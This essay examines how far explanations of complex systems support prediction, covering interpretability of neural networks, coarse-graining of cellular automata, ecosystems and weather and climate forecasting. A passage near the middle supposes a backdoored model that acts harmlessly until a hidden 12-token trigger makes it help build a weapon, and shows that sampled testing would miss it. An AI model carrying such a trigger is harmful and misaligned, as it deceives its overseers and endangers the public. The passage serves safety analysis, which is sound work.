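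Most existing tools for explaining AI address narrow questions, such as which pixels influenced one decision, or what change to a loan application would have reversed the decision. Kästner and Crook think that no number of such answers will show how a system behaves on new inputs. They instead recommend the methods of the life sciences, in which researchers break a behaviour down into smaller functions and find the components responsible for each.

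One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When people stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights influential pixels would pick out the label, but that wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. Kästner and Crook write that no one could have foreseen the problem through ordinary reliability testing. That is a little too strong, since a test with labelled objects would have revealed it, but finding the neurons gives researchers a reason to think of that test.

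Kästner and Crook's main case is a circuit of about 50,000 weights that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that simple edge filters in this circuit feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers showed them artificial curves and found that changing the colour and fill made no difference. One of the team then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the proposed algorithm, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false.

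They admit that such work takes much more time, money and skill than applying a standard tool, and that it will not precisely predict all the effects of a model in a particular social setting, which they call "generally intractable". But they expect it to help people anticipate how a model may react to new situations and change its behaviour by altering the right component. They are promising answers to Woodward's what-if questions, and they have some for curve detection.

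*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) classes interpretability as a natural science because of its methods, although the objects it studies are artificial and formal. A network is a mathematical object, and researchers can repeat every experiment on it perfectly, but they seldom prove theorems about it. They observe, conjecture and experiment, as biologists do, to find out why the network handles unfamiliar inputs the way it does.

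Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. People know the implementation of neural networks almost completely, but are missing much of the goal and the algorithm. Knowing the goal is functional understanding, and knowing the algorithm is mechanistic understanding. Statistical understanding has no place in Marr's scheme because it concerns only how often each output occurs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare trusting a model purely on its track record to trusting an oracle.

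An explanation can also get every output right and still be wrong about the algorithm. Suppose one pupil works out 15 × 12 as 150 + 30, and another works it out as 144 + 36. Both get 180, but a description of one pupil's method would be wrong for the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the model's, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. The hand-built curve detector responds similarly to the original, but to meet the second standard, its edge and line detectors must also match the original's.

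Faithfulness alone can't be the goal, because an exact copy of the network is perfectly faithful. A good explanation must also be shorter than what it explains and in a form people can follow, which rules out a compressed copy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume such explanations exist, and acknowledge that this is a conjecture. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless this is true. The curve detectors support the conjecture. Wolfram trained cellular automata that did their tasks with no mechanism he could identify, which is evidence against extending the conjecture to everything training produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that some models memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

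### Telling understanding from the feeling of it

A sceptic can reply that understanding without prediction is only a feeling. The philosopher J. D. Trout made a general case for this suspicion in 2002. As Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Trout attributed the feeling to hindsight and overconfidence. After an event, people settle on a story they would never have come up with beforehand, and the story feels like insight. According to *Understanding Physics* (2021), Trout concluded that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, which depends on an explanation that is at least approximately correct. A neatly labelled circuit diagram could easily produce the feeling in someone who doesn't understand the model.

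Douglas agrees that the feeling of understanding is no evidence of accuracy, but she thinks explanations are useful because people can't hold all the facts about a complicated world in their heads. Explanations help people think of new predictions, which then test the explanations. Douglas requires only that an explanation lead to other predictions that people can check. The symmetry thesis was too strict because it required an explanation to predict the event it explains. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails Douglas's requirement because it leads to no successful predictions. The theory that low pressure brings rain leads to many predictions, and when some fail, forecasters learn that temperature and moisture also matter.

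The sceptic is therefore right about explanations that yield no predictions, since nothing would distinguish them from a pleasant story. But an explanation can pass Douglas's test without yielding fine-grained predictions.

Such a test is fairly easy to design for neural networks. Researchers could give some people the proposed explanation of a model, others an equally plausible but false one, and the rest only a sample of the model's inputs and outputs. Everyone would then predict whether a behaviour will increase, decrease or stay the same when someone removes a component or tries a new kind of input. Over 40 such predictions, someone guessing at random would get about 13 right on average, and would get 20 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

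People given the false explanation should feel that they understand the model as well as people given the real one do. If they also score as well, the real explanation has added only a feeling of understanding. If people given only the sample score as well too, statistical understanding would have been enough. Irreducibility doesn't prevent this test, because the researchers can find the right answers by running the model.

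A false theory can still pass if the questions are too narrow. Philosophers disagree about whether its users understand anything. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum of views. De Regt holds that a theory has to be intelligible to its users but need not be true. In the eighteenth century, many scientists believed that heat was a weightless fluid that nothing could create or destroy. Someone who believed this could have correctly calculated how much heat leaks through the walls of a house, but would have gone wrong about friction, which produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. So the test has to include the kinds of conditions in which people will later rely on the explanation.

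## How can a system be unpredictable in detail but predictable in outline?

Coarse-grained prediction is possible only if some features of a system follow their own rules, so that people can work out those features without tracking everything underneath. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for such rules in cellular automata, including some that appear to be irreducible. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) reported that they had found such rules in most cases, and *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gave the details.

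### Replacing blocks of cells with single cells

Their method cuts a row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with one cell, whose colour depends only on what was in the block. Call this replacement P, the automaton's rule f and the row x. The coarse-graining works if there is another rule g such that, for every row x,

P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x)).

The left side runs the original rule for N steps and then shrinks the result, while the right side shrinks the row first and then runs the new rule, g, for one step. If the two always agree, anyone who only wants the shrunken picture can discard the original row and run g on a row N times shorter, for N times fewer steps. P has to discard some information, but it can't turn every block the same colour, because that would satisfy the condition without describing anything.

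Rule 146 shows how this works. It produces patterns that look random. A new cell is black if the three cells above it are all black, or if exactly one of them is black and it isn't the middle one. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and made the coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. With black as 1 and white as 0, take the nine cells 111 111 010. Each step loses a cell at either end, because the neighbours there are unknown, so three steps give

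111111010 → 1111000 → 11010 → 000.

The middle block ends up as 000, which shrinks to 0. Shrinking first instead turns the nine cells into 1 1 0. The coarse rule, Rule 128, makes a cell black only if all three cells above it are black, so it also gives 0.

| Nine cells at the start | Middle block after three steps of Rule 146 | Shrunk afterwards | Shrunk at the start | After one step of Rule 128 |
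|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 111 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 111 111 010 | 000 | 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 |
| 111 111 000 | 010 | 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 |

Of the 512 possible starting patterns of nine cells, only the all-black one can make the middle block solid black after three steps. Checking the combinations shows that Rule 146 produces three black cells in a row only from five black cells in a row. Those five can come only from seven in the step before, and those seven only from nine. Rule 128 likewise makes the middle coarse cell black only if all three coarse cells were black.

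Rule 128 is simple enough to predict without running it. Under Rule 146, a solid stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end per step, and no new stretch of three or more ever forms. A stretch of 1,001 black cells with white cells on either side therefore has 201 left after 400 steps. People can forecast this aspect of Rule 146 by subtraction, even though the process looks random.

But the forecast leaves out nearly everything else. The last two rows of the table have the same coarse description but different cells after three steps, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found that such differences can spread without limit. From a random start, the coarse description also soon becomes white almost everywhere. After 15 steps, a given block is solid black only if 33 particular cells were all black at the start, a chance of 1 in 8.6 billion. The coarse description is still correct, but the cells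 underneath keep changing as unpredictably as before.

### How often this works

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, the two-colour rules in which each cell depends on the three cells above it. The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these with left and right or black and white swapped. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched every two-colour coarse-graining with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for those 16 rules, and left open whether any exist. So Rule 30 has no known shortcut and no known coarse description of this kind.

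The figure of 240 also includes some coarse-grainings that predict very little. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that has been proved able to run any program. Under this rule, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If P turns that pattern black and every other block of five white, the coarse picture is all white after one step and stays that way. This satisfies the condition but predicts only that 01010 won't appear. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial, and many of Song and Grochow's new coarse-grainings are of the same type. This method can't work for Rule 30, which can produce any finite pattern.

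Other coarse-grainings of Rule 110 keep too much detail to make prediction easier. With blocks of six cells, P can merge two of the 64 possible blocks, leaving 63 colours. The two blocks lead to the same future, so merging them discards nothing that affects later cells, but the new automaton is as hard to predict as the old one. To give a simpler rule, P has to discard differences that do affect later cells, and it can do this only if those effects never appear in the coarse-grained automaton.

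Rule 184, a toy model of one-lane traffic, is a more useful case. A black cell is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with the number of cars in it, which gave a three-colour automaton that shows where the road is empty, flowing or jammed. This discards the exact positions of the cars within each pair, but someone studying traffic jams may not need them.

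Coarse-grainings are far more common than chance would suggest. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have one. Grouping cells in pairs turns a two-colour rule into a four-colour one, but when Israeli and Goldenfeld tried random four-colour rules, only about one in 16 million could be coarse-grained. They think elementary rules do better because their tables of what each group of blocks turns into, however large, come from a rule that fits in eight bits, and so are full of regularities. They could support this explanation only with experiments.

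### The same condition for neural networks

Researchers use a version of this condition to define when a simple description of a neural network is correct. They call it causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is a simpler algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. An intervention i changes the network, for example by fixing some neurons at chosen values, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that. The algorithm must therefore correctly describe what the network would do under these interventions as well as what it does without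 them.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. In a small network with weights set by hand, two neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ for the first pair and replace negative results with zero. Both neurons are zero exactly when the first two objects are the same, so together they represent whether the first pair matches. Suppose the first pair differs and the second matches, so the network answers no. Forcing both neurons to zero changes the answer to yes, just as changing the result of the first check does in the algorithm.

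A network that learned the same task by training was harder to describe. Researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables until they rotated the space of neuron activities, which means replacing the activities with weighted sums of them.

Deciding how much freedom to allow in the translation is a serious problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, such translations scored almost perfectly even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A flexible enough translation can do the computing that the network was supposed to do. The resulting description is rich, but people learn nothing about the network from it, which is the opposite fault from the trivial description of Rule 110. Allowing only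 rotations and similar linear maps avoids the problem, but this is justified only if networks store information linearly.

Exact matches are also rare, so researchers measure how closely the algorithm matches the network. The main method, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another and checks how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023), which applies the same condition to causal models in general, averages the error over all interventions, weighting each equally. If a description fails on one intervention in 10,000, the average error barely changes, even if only that intervention leads to harm.

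### Gases and ecosystems

The ideal gas law, PV = NkT, is probably the most successful coarse description in science. It relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to its number of molecules N, with k a constant. A cubic metre of air contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and nobody can predict the path of any one of them beyond a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) notes. Yet heating a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvins raises the pressure by 10 percent, whatever paths the individual molecules take.

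The law works because the pressure is an average over a huge number of small, nearly independent impacts. The random spread of that average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of impacts. For 100 impacts it is a tenth of the spread for a single impact, and for 10²⁵ it is less than a trillionth. Unlike Rule 146, the law isn't exact for every starting state. From some starting arrangements, the molecules would all rush into one corner, but these arrangements are so rare that nobody should expect to see one.

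Averaging works much less well if the parts influence one another. If every pair of N parts has a correlation of ρ, the spread of their average, relative to that of a single part, is

√(1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)).

If the parts are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the average of 10,000 of them has 1 percent of the spread of a single part. If the correlation between parts is 0.1, the figure is about 32 percent, and adding more parts barely reduces it.

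*The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage, Gross and Kauffman, 2011) argues that most ecosystems can be predicted only by letting them run. Its favourable case is a forest, where the overall mix of species is roughly predictable even though nobody can say which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy. The paper argues that most ecosystems are "small-to-middle-number systems", which have too many interacting parts to follow individually. The parts don't average out either, because there are too few of them and they are too unevenly mixed, since what happens to a plant depends mainly on its neighbours. Organisms also keep creating new opportunities for others, as trees did for climbing animals, so the list of possible outcomes changes over time. Coarse-graining may still help, but some measures of a landscape change predictably as the scale increases and others don't,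 and the paper doubts that any general theory can predict which.

Their evidence that ecosystems are computationally irreducible is weak. They cite biologists' failure to predict which introduced species will become invasive, but biologists could equally have failed because they didn't know how the species interact. The paper itself distinguishes the best prediction any model could make from the best that existing models achieve, and a failed forecast measures only what existing models achieve. Pennekamp et al. (2017) contrast this pessimism with other ecologists' reports of precise and reliable predictions from mechanistic models. The point about averaging, however, doesn't depend on irreducibility.

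### Which side neural networks fall on

A large model has billions of weights, which is enough parts to average. Before training, when the weights are random, a wide layer is rather like a gas, because each neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions. Training makes the network more like an ecosystem. Its parts now have different functions, so a neuron that responds to the word "phone" can't replace one that responds to curves, and a change in an early layer can affect everything after it.

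Some systems have good coarse descriptions that don't come from averaging. A computer chip has billions of transistors with very different roles, so their average voltage is little use for predicting what the chip will do. But the program it runs describes its behavior almost perfectly, because engineers designed the circuits to treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Coarse descriptions of neural networks, where they exist, are mostly of this kind. The network for comparing pairs, for example, has a variable for "the first pair matches" because it needs that information for its task.

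Recent evidence suggests that language models have many such variables. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find them in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and other tasks. As of 2025, they knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear map, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear ones. The evidence is encouraging, but it partly reflects what researchers looked for, since most of these studies assumed a linear map from the start. The studies also cover one task at a time, so they are far from providing a coarse description of a whole model.

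Israeli and Goldenfeld's reason for expecting coarse descriptions doesn't apply to large models either, because they limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. An elementary automaton's rule takes eight bits, whereas a large model's weights can take more than a trillion.

The answer probably depends on what people want to predict. The pruning results suggest that an image classifier's overall accuracy, like the pressure of a gas, is insensitive to many of the details, but that its behaviour on unusual images is sensitive to them. A model that works as an agent among people and other programs is even more like an ecosystem, because its surroundings respond to what it does and keep producing situations that nobody has studied.

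### Predicting the pattern but not the event

In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), the economist Friedrich Hayek contrasted explaining an event in detail with "explanation of the principle", which means knowing how a kind of system works without having the facts needed to work out a particular case. He thought the sciences of complex phenomena often have to settle for the latter. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Nobody can measure every player's attention, muscles and lungs at each moment, so nobody can calculate the result. But anyone who knows the rules can say what kinds of moves to expect and what kinds won't happen.

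An explanation of the principle, in Hayek's sense, predicts a pattern and rules out some outcomes without identifying which one will occur. Hayek accepted that this is second best, since a theory that rules out less is harder to refute, but he insisted that people can still test it. In his example the obstacle is missing information, while in Rule 30 it is the work of computing the steps, but some outcomes can be ruled out in both cases. For Rule 30, the proof that no column settles permanently on one colour if the first row has a finite number of black cells is an explanation of this kind. How useful such an explanation is depends on what it rules out. Knowing that Rule 110 will not produce 01010 is of little use, but climate scientists make valuable claims about averages without forecasting the weather on a given day.

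The philosopher Mark Bedau defined a large-scale feature as weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the behaviour of the parts but people can derive it only by simulating them. A formula gives the position of a swinging pendulum at any time, so its position isn't weakly emergent. The position of the ball in a pinball machine apparently is, because people can find it only by playing the game or simulating it. Bedau relied on computational irreducibility to guarantee that no one will ever find a formula for a weakly emergent feature.

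Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, replies that irreducibility gives no such guarantee. It rules out only predictions that cover every case, extend into the unlimited future or are perfectly precise, and no science makes predictions like that. Bedau could count only perfect predictions, but then every natural process would be emergent and the word would distinguish nothing. If he also counts good approximations, irreducibility no longer shows that prediction is impossible. The philosopher Philippe Huneman adds that an emergent system must have stable large-scale regularities, which coarse-graining might reveal. Tabatabaei Ghomi sees progress in treating emergence as a matter of how much coarse-graining a system needs, but doubts that anyone can measure this without arbitrary choices.

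The criticism is right about Bedau's guarantee, but the claim that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view of an automaton is too strong. Nobody has found a coarse-graining of Rule 30, and the known ones for Rule 110 either give almost no information or keep nearly all of its complexity. Accepting less precision also doesn't help with some questions, such as whether the centre cell of Rule 30 is black or white at step 1,000,000, where an approximate answer is a guess.

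### What a coarse description leaves out

A coarse description may not preserve the feature someone cares about. A description P can settle a question about a state only if any two states with the same description also have the same answer. That is, P(x) = P(y) must imply Q(x) = Q(y), where Q(x) is the answer for state x. For Rule 146, the description determines whether a block is solid black but not whether its middle cell is black, because 000 and 010 have the same description.

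Observers have some choice of coarse-graining, but not much. Israeli and Goldenfeld often found several for the same automaton, and an observer can pick the one that suits their interests. But the automaton's rule determines which ones are valid, and these may all leave out the property that interests the observer. A valid coarse-graining doesn't necessarily pick out structure in the automaton's patterns, so Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, used mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, to study which ones do.

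A description can predict a model's ordinary behaviour well without showing whether the model is safe. Suppose a model follows a simple, harmless algorithm unless its input contains a particular sequence of 12 tokens, in which case it helps the user build a weapon. There are far too many such sequences to try, so researchers who test the algorithm on sampled inputs will almost certainly find that it matches the model every time. It may explain the model's ordinary behaviour very well, but it gives the same harmless prediction with and without the sequence, so they can't use it to determine whether the model is safe. For that, they would need a description with a variable for whatever triggers the harm, and they would have to show that nothing it leaves out can cause harm too.

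## How do weather and climate scientists support claims that no forecast can reach?

Climate scientists predict average temperatures decades ahead, although nobody can forecast a particular day's weather much more than two weeks ahead. They have worked with this limit since the 1960s, and their methods show what people can still claim about a system they can't predict in detail.

A conventional weather forecast is a simulation. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, starts from the latest observations and applies the physics of air, heat and moisture in steps of a few minutes or less. Instruments can't measure everything, so the starting state always contains errors, and these grow because the atmosphere is chaotic.

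### The forecast horizon

Suppose small errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size E. With an initial error of e, the forecast lasts

2 × log₂(E/e) days.

If e is one thirty-second of E, that is 10 days. Each tenfold reduction in e adds log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, which take just under seven days. On this calculation, there is no final limit.

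The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. His *Climatic Predictability* (1975) gives doubling times of two to four days for errors in large weather systems. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, explains that errors in individual clouds double faster than errors in the storms around them, and errors in the smaller eddies below the clouds double faster still. Small features also affect larger ones, so their errors spread to larger scales.

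Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres across to the largest weather patterns, and each halving of size shortens the time by 37 percent, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. The stages then take 5, 3.1, 2.0, 1.2 days and so on. Their sum never exceeds 13.5 days, so the forecast horizon is finite. Perfectly observing everything larger than about 2 kilometres would give a horizon of 13.4 days, and observing everything smaller as well would add about three hours.

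The argument depends on small features holding enough energy. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with a "5/3" energy spectrum, in which small features hold a fairly large share of the energy. In the real atmosphere, that spectrum holds only below about 400 kilometres. More realistic simulations still point to a limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite estimates of 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. They trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who worked from a five-day doubling time for errors.

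### Weather models that learn from records

Since about 2022, neural networks have offered another way to forecast. Developers train them on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the atmosphere's state from an earlier one, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as input extends the forecast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, note that such models beat the best physics-based ones on common measures for up to 10 days ahead, and run up to 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. These networks are therefore a shortcut past the conventional simulation for large-scale weather.

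The networks don't reproduce the error growth that Lorenz described. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran one of them, Pangu-Weather, from starting states that differed by tiny amounts. The differences grew so slowly at first that someone relying on the model would wrongly conclude that predictability is unlimited.

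*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six AI models and a physics-based one. Selz and Craig varied the initial differences from the full uncertainty in today's observations down to a thousandth of it. In the physics-based model, the horizon lengthened steadily until the uncertainty had shrunk to about a tenth of its present size, then more slowly, and levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In some AI models the horizon did not level off, and in the others it did so only because of numerical noise. For two of those, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the noise vanished when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

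They see no sign that this harms everyday forecasts, which start with errors far too large for the butterfly effect to matter. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts, and these also missed the rapid early growth of small errors. Three of the four also failed to reproduce the expected flow of energy from small to large scales, despite forecasting well. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't show that a model has the right mechanism.

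Vonich and Hakim used an AI model, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to shrink the error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at day 10 by 86 percent on average. For a subset of those times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard. Nobody can forecast this way, because the method needs the future weather as an input. But they argued that if some starting state leads to the right weather a month later, the atmosphere must be at least that predictable on large scales.

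Fitting the weather record isn't trivial, since the starting state contains only 1.6 percent as many numbers as the record. But the adjustments may have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent on day 4, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast that day.

Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes this worry more serious. They kept the starting state fixed and slightly adjusted GraphCast's weights to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting state and 80 percent for adjusting both. They can't tell from the fit whether the original error lay in the observations or in the model. They now say they are less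 certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit, because they don't know where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. The case against a limit of around two weeks is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025.

### Ensembles and calibration

Forecasters handle uncertainty about the starting state by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an ensemble of 50 such forecasts. If it rains in London in 35 of them, the simplest estimate of the chance of rain is 70 percent.

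That estimate can be wrong, because the model has faults and the 50 starting states may not cover the real uncertainty. Smith's *Predictability past, predictability present* treats turning a set of simulations into a probability as a separate problem. Forecasters can correct the estimate by checking past forecasts. If it rained on only 60 of the last 100 days for which 35 of the 50 simulations predicted rain, they can announce a 60 percent chance instead of 70 percent.

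People can check 70 percent forecasts of rain only over many days, because on any single day it either rains or it doesn't. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Out of 100 days with a 70 percent chance of rain, about 70 should be wet. If the forecasts are calibrated and the days are independent, the count will usually fall between 61 and 79. A count of 50 would show that the forecaster is overconfident.

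Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 90 days out of 300. A forecaster who says 30 percent every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster says 70 percent on 100 of the days, of which 70 are wet, and 10 percent on the other 200, of which 20 are wet. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.13.

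Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration in unusual conditions. Of the 100 days with a 70 percent forecast, perhaps 90 had ordinary winds, and it rained on 67 of them. The other 10 had a rare wind pattern, and it rained on only 3. The total is still 70, but the forecast badly misled anyone who relied on it during the rare pattern.

### Two kinds of prediction

Ensembles make the best use of what people know about the starting state, but after a few weeks that knowledge barely helps predict daily weather. Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first predicts the order of events, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second predicts how the statistics of the weather would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* also uses "predictability of the first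 kind" for an initial condition problem, which means predicting what a system will do next from its measured state.

The seasons show why scientists can predict the effects of changed conditions even when the starting state no longer matters. Nobody can predict the temperature in Chicago at noon on 15 July next year, but July will be warmer than January whatever today's winds are, because the city gets more sunlight in July. *Predictability of Weather and Climate* (Palmer and Hagedorn, 2006) treats both weather and climate predictions as forecasts of probability distributions. A forecast from today's weather starts with a narrow distribution, which spreads until it matches the usual range for the season. More sunlight or more carbon dioxide shifts that usual range.

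A rough calculation shows how little detail such a prediction can need. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and in the long run must send the same amount back to space. Doubling carbon dioxide initially holds back about 3.7 watts, or 1.5 percent. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so warming of about 0.4 percent restores the balance. The Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins, and 0.4 percent of that is about 1°C. This calculation leaves out clouds, ice and water vapour, which change the answer considerably, but including them doesn't require knowing which storms will occur.

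Lorenz didn't think this kind of prediction was guaranteed to work. Some systems have more than one stable climate under the same conditions, and the starting state can determine which one lasts. He called these systems intransitive, and noted that some simple climate models have both an ice-age state and a warm one. Other systems stay in one pattern for a very long time before switching. That makes next year easier to forecast but the long-run statistics harder to find, because a simulation has to run long enough to include the switches.

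### A warmer surface and a colder stratosphere

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald made a prediction of this kind in 1967, in *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity*. Their model represented the whole atmosphere as one column of air, with no weather. It calculated how sunlight and infrared radiation heated and cooled each layer, and mixed the air vertically wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5°C per kilometre of height.

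In the column model, doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by about 2.4°C, but by only 1.3°C if the amount of water vapour was kept fixed. The difference arises because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Few people could have found the size of this effect by looking at a full simulation, but in the column model researchers could switch it off and measure the change.

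The model also predicted that the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, would cool. Ozone heats that layer by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight, and carbon dioxide cools it by radiating infrared to space. Adding carbon dioxide increases the heat loss but leaves the heating from ozone about the same. A brighter sun would have warmed both the surface and the stratosphere, so a cooling stratosphere above a warming surface helps to identify carbon dioxide as the cause.

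Satellites have measured stratospheric temperatures continuously since the late 1970s, and over that time the stratosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed. Ozone loss caused much of the cooling in the lower stratosphere, so cooling in the higher layers is better evidence for the effect of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide rose from about 322 parts per million in 1967 to about 425 in recent years, which is 0.4 of a doubling. The 1967 figure implies 0.9°C of surface warming for that rise, and the observed warming is a little over 1°C. The close match is partly luck, because other greenhouse gases have added warming, while air pollution and the slow response of the oceans have held some back. The stratospheric cooling is the more impressive success because it was surprising and contradicts a rival explanation.

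### Held's warning

Climate models have grown far more detailed since 1967 and can now produce realistic storms, monsoons and ocean currents. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), the climate scientist Isaac Held warned that understanding wasn't keeping up. Someone can run a comprehensive model and still not know why it gives its result. If two such models predict different future rainfall, it may be hard to tell which of the many differences between them is responsible, or which model to believe.

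Held's remedy was a hierarchy of models. The simplest represent systems such as the column of air. More complex ones represent, for example, a globe without moisture, then a planet covered entirely by ocean, and finally a planet with continents, ice and vegetation. Researchers work out an explanation at one level and check whether it still holds at the next. Held compared this with biology, where scientists learn about humans by studying bacteria, flies and mice. Evolution produced the related organisms that biologists study, but climate scientists have to build their own models and agree to study the same ones for long enough to understand them.

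Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) have since used a hierarchy to explain the missing butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, they trained networks on real weather records, on output from a simplified climate model, and on a set of equations by Lorenz with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. For the equations, they trained 12 networks with the same design and changed only the data. Networks trained on just the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data had something like it, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times larger.

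Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version gave them for only 2.0 days, and its small errors grew much faster. Part of that drop may be because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often, so its ordinary errors accumulate. The experiment with Lorenz's equations gives clearer evidence, suggesting that coarse-graining the training data lets a network learn the average effect of small, fast features without their rapid error growth. They reached this explanation by changing the networks' training data, without interpreting any weights.

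### Building for storms that nobody can date

An engineer designing an office block can't find out when the worst storm of the next 50 years will arrive, and doesn't need to. The building only has to withstand it. Engineers describe storms by their return period. A 100-year wind is one that the strongest wind of any given year has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one wind stronger than the T-year wind in n years is

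1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

Over 50 years, a building has a 39 percent chance of being hit by a wind stronger than the 100-year wind, which is too high. The American standard uses a 700-year wind for ordinary buildings, which lowers the chance to 7 percent, and a 3,000-year wind for hospitals and other essential buildings, which lowers it to under 2 percent.

Hardly any weather station has 700 years of measurements, so engineers extrapolate. They take the strongest wind from each year on record and fit a curve to these values. One common curve gives a T-year wind of

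a − b × ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)),

where a and b come from the data. If a is 30 metres per second and b is 3, the 100-year wind is 43.8 metres per second and the 700-year wind is 49.7. The force on a wall grows with the square of the wind speed, so designing for the rarer storm means designing for nearly 30 percent more force. Sevenfold rarer storms are therefore affordable to plan for, as long as the curve has the right shape.

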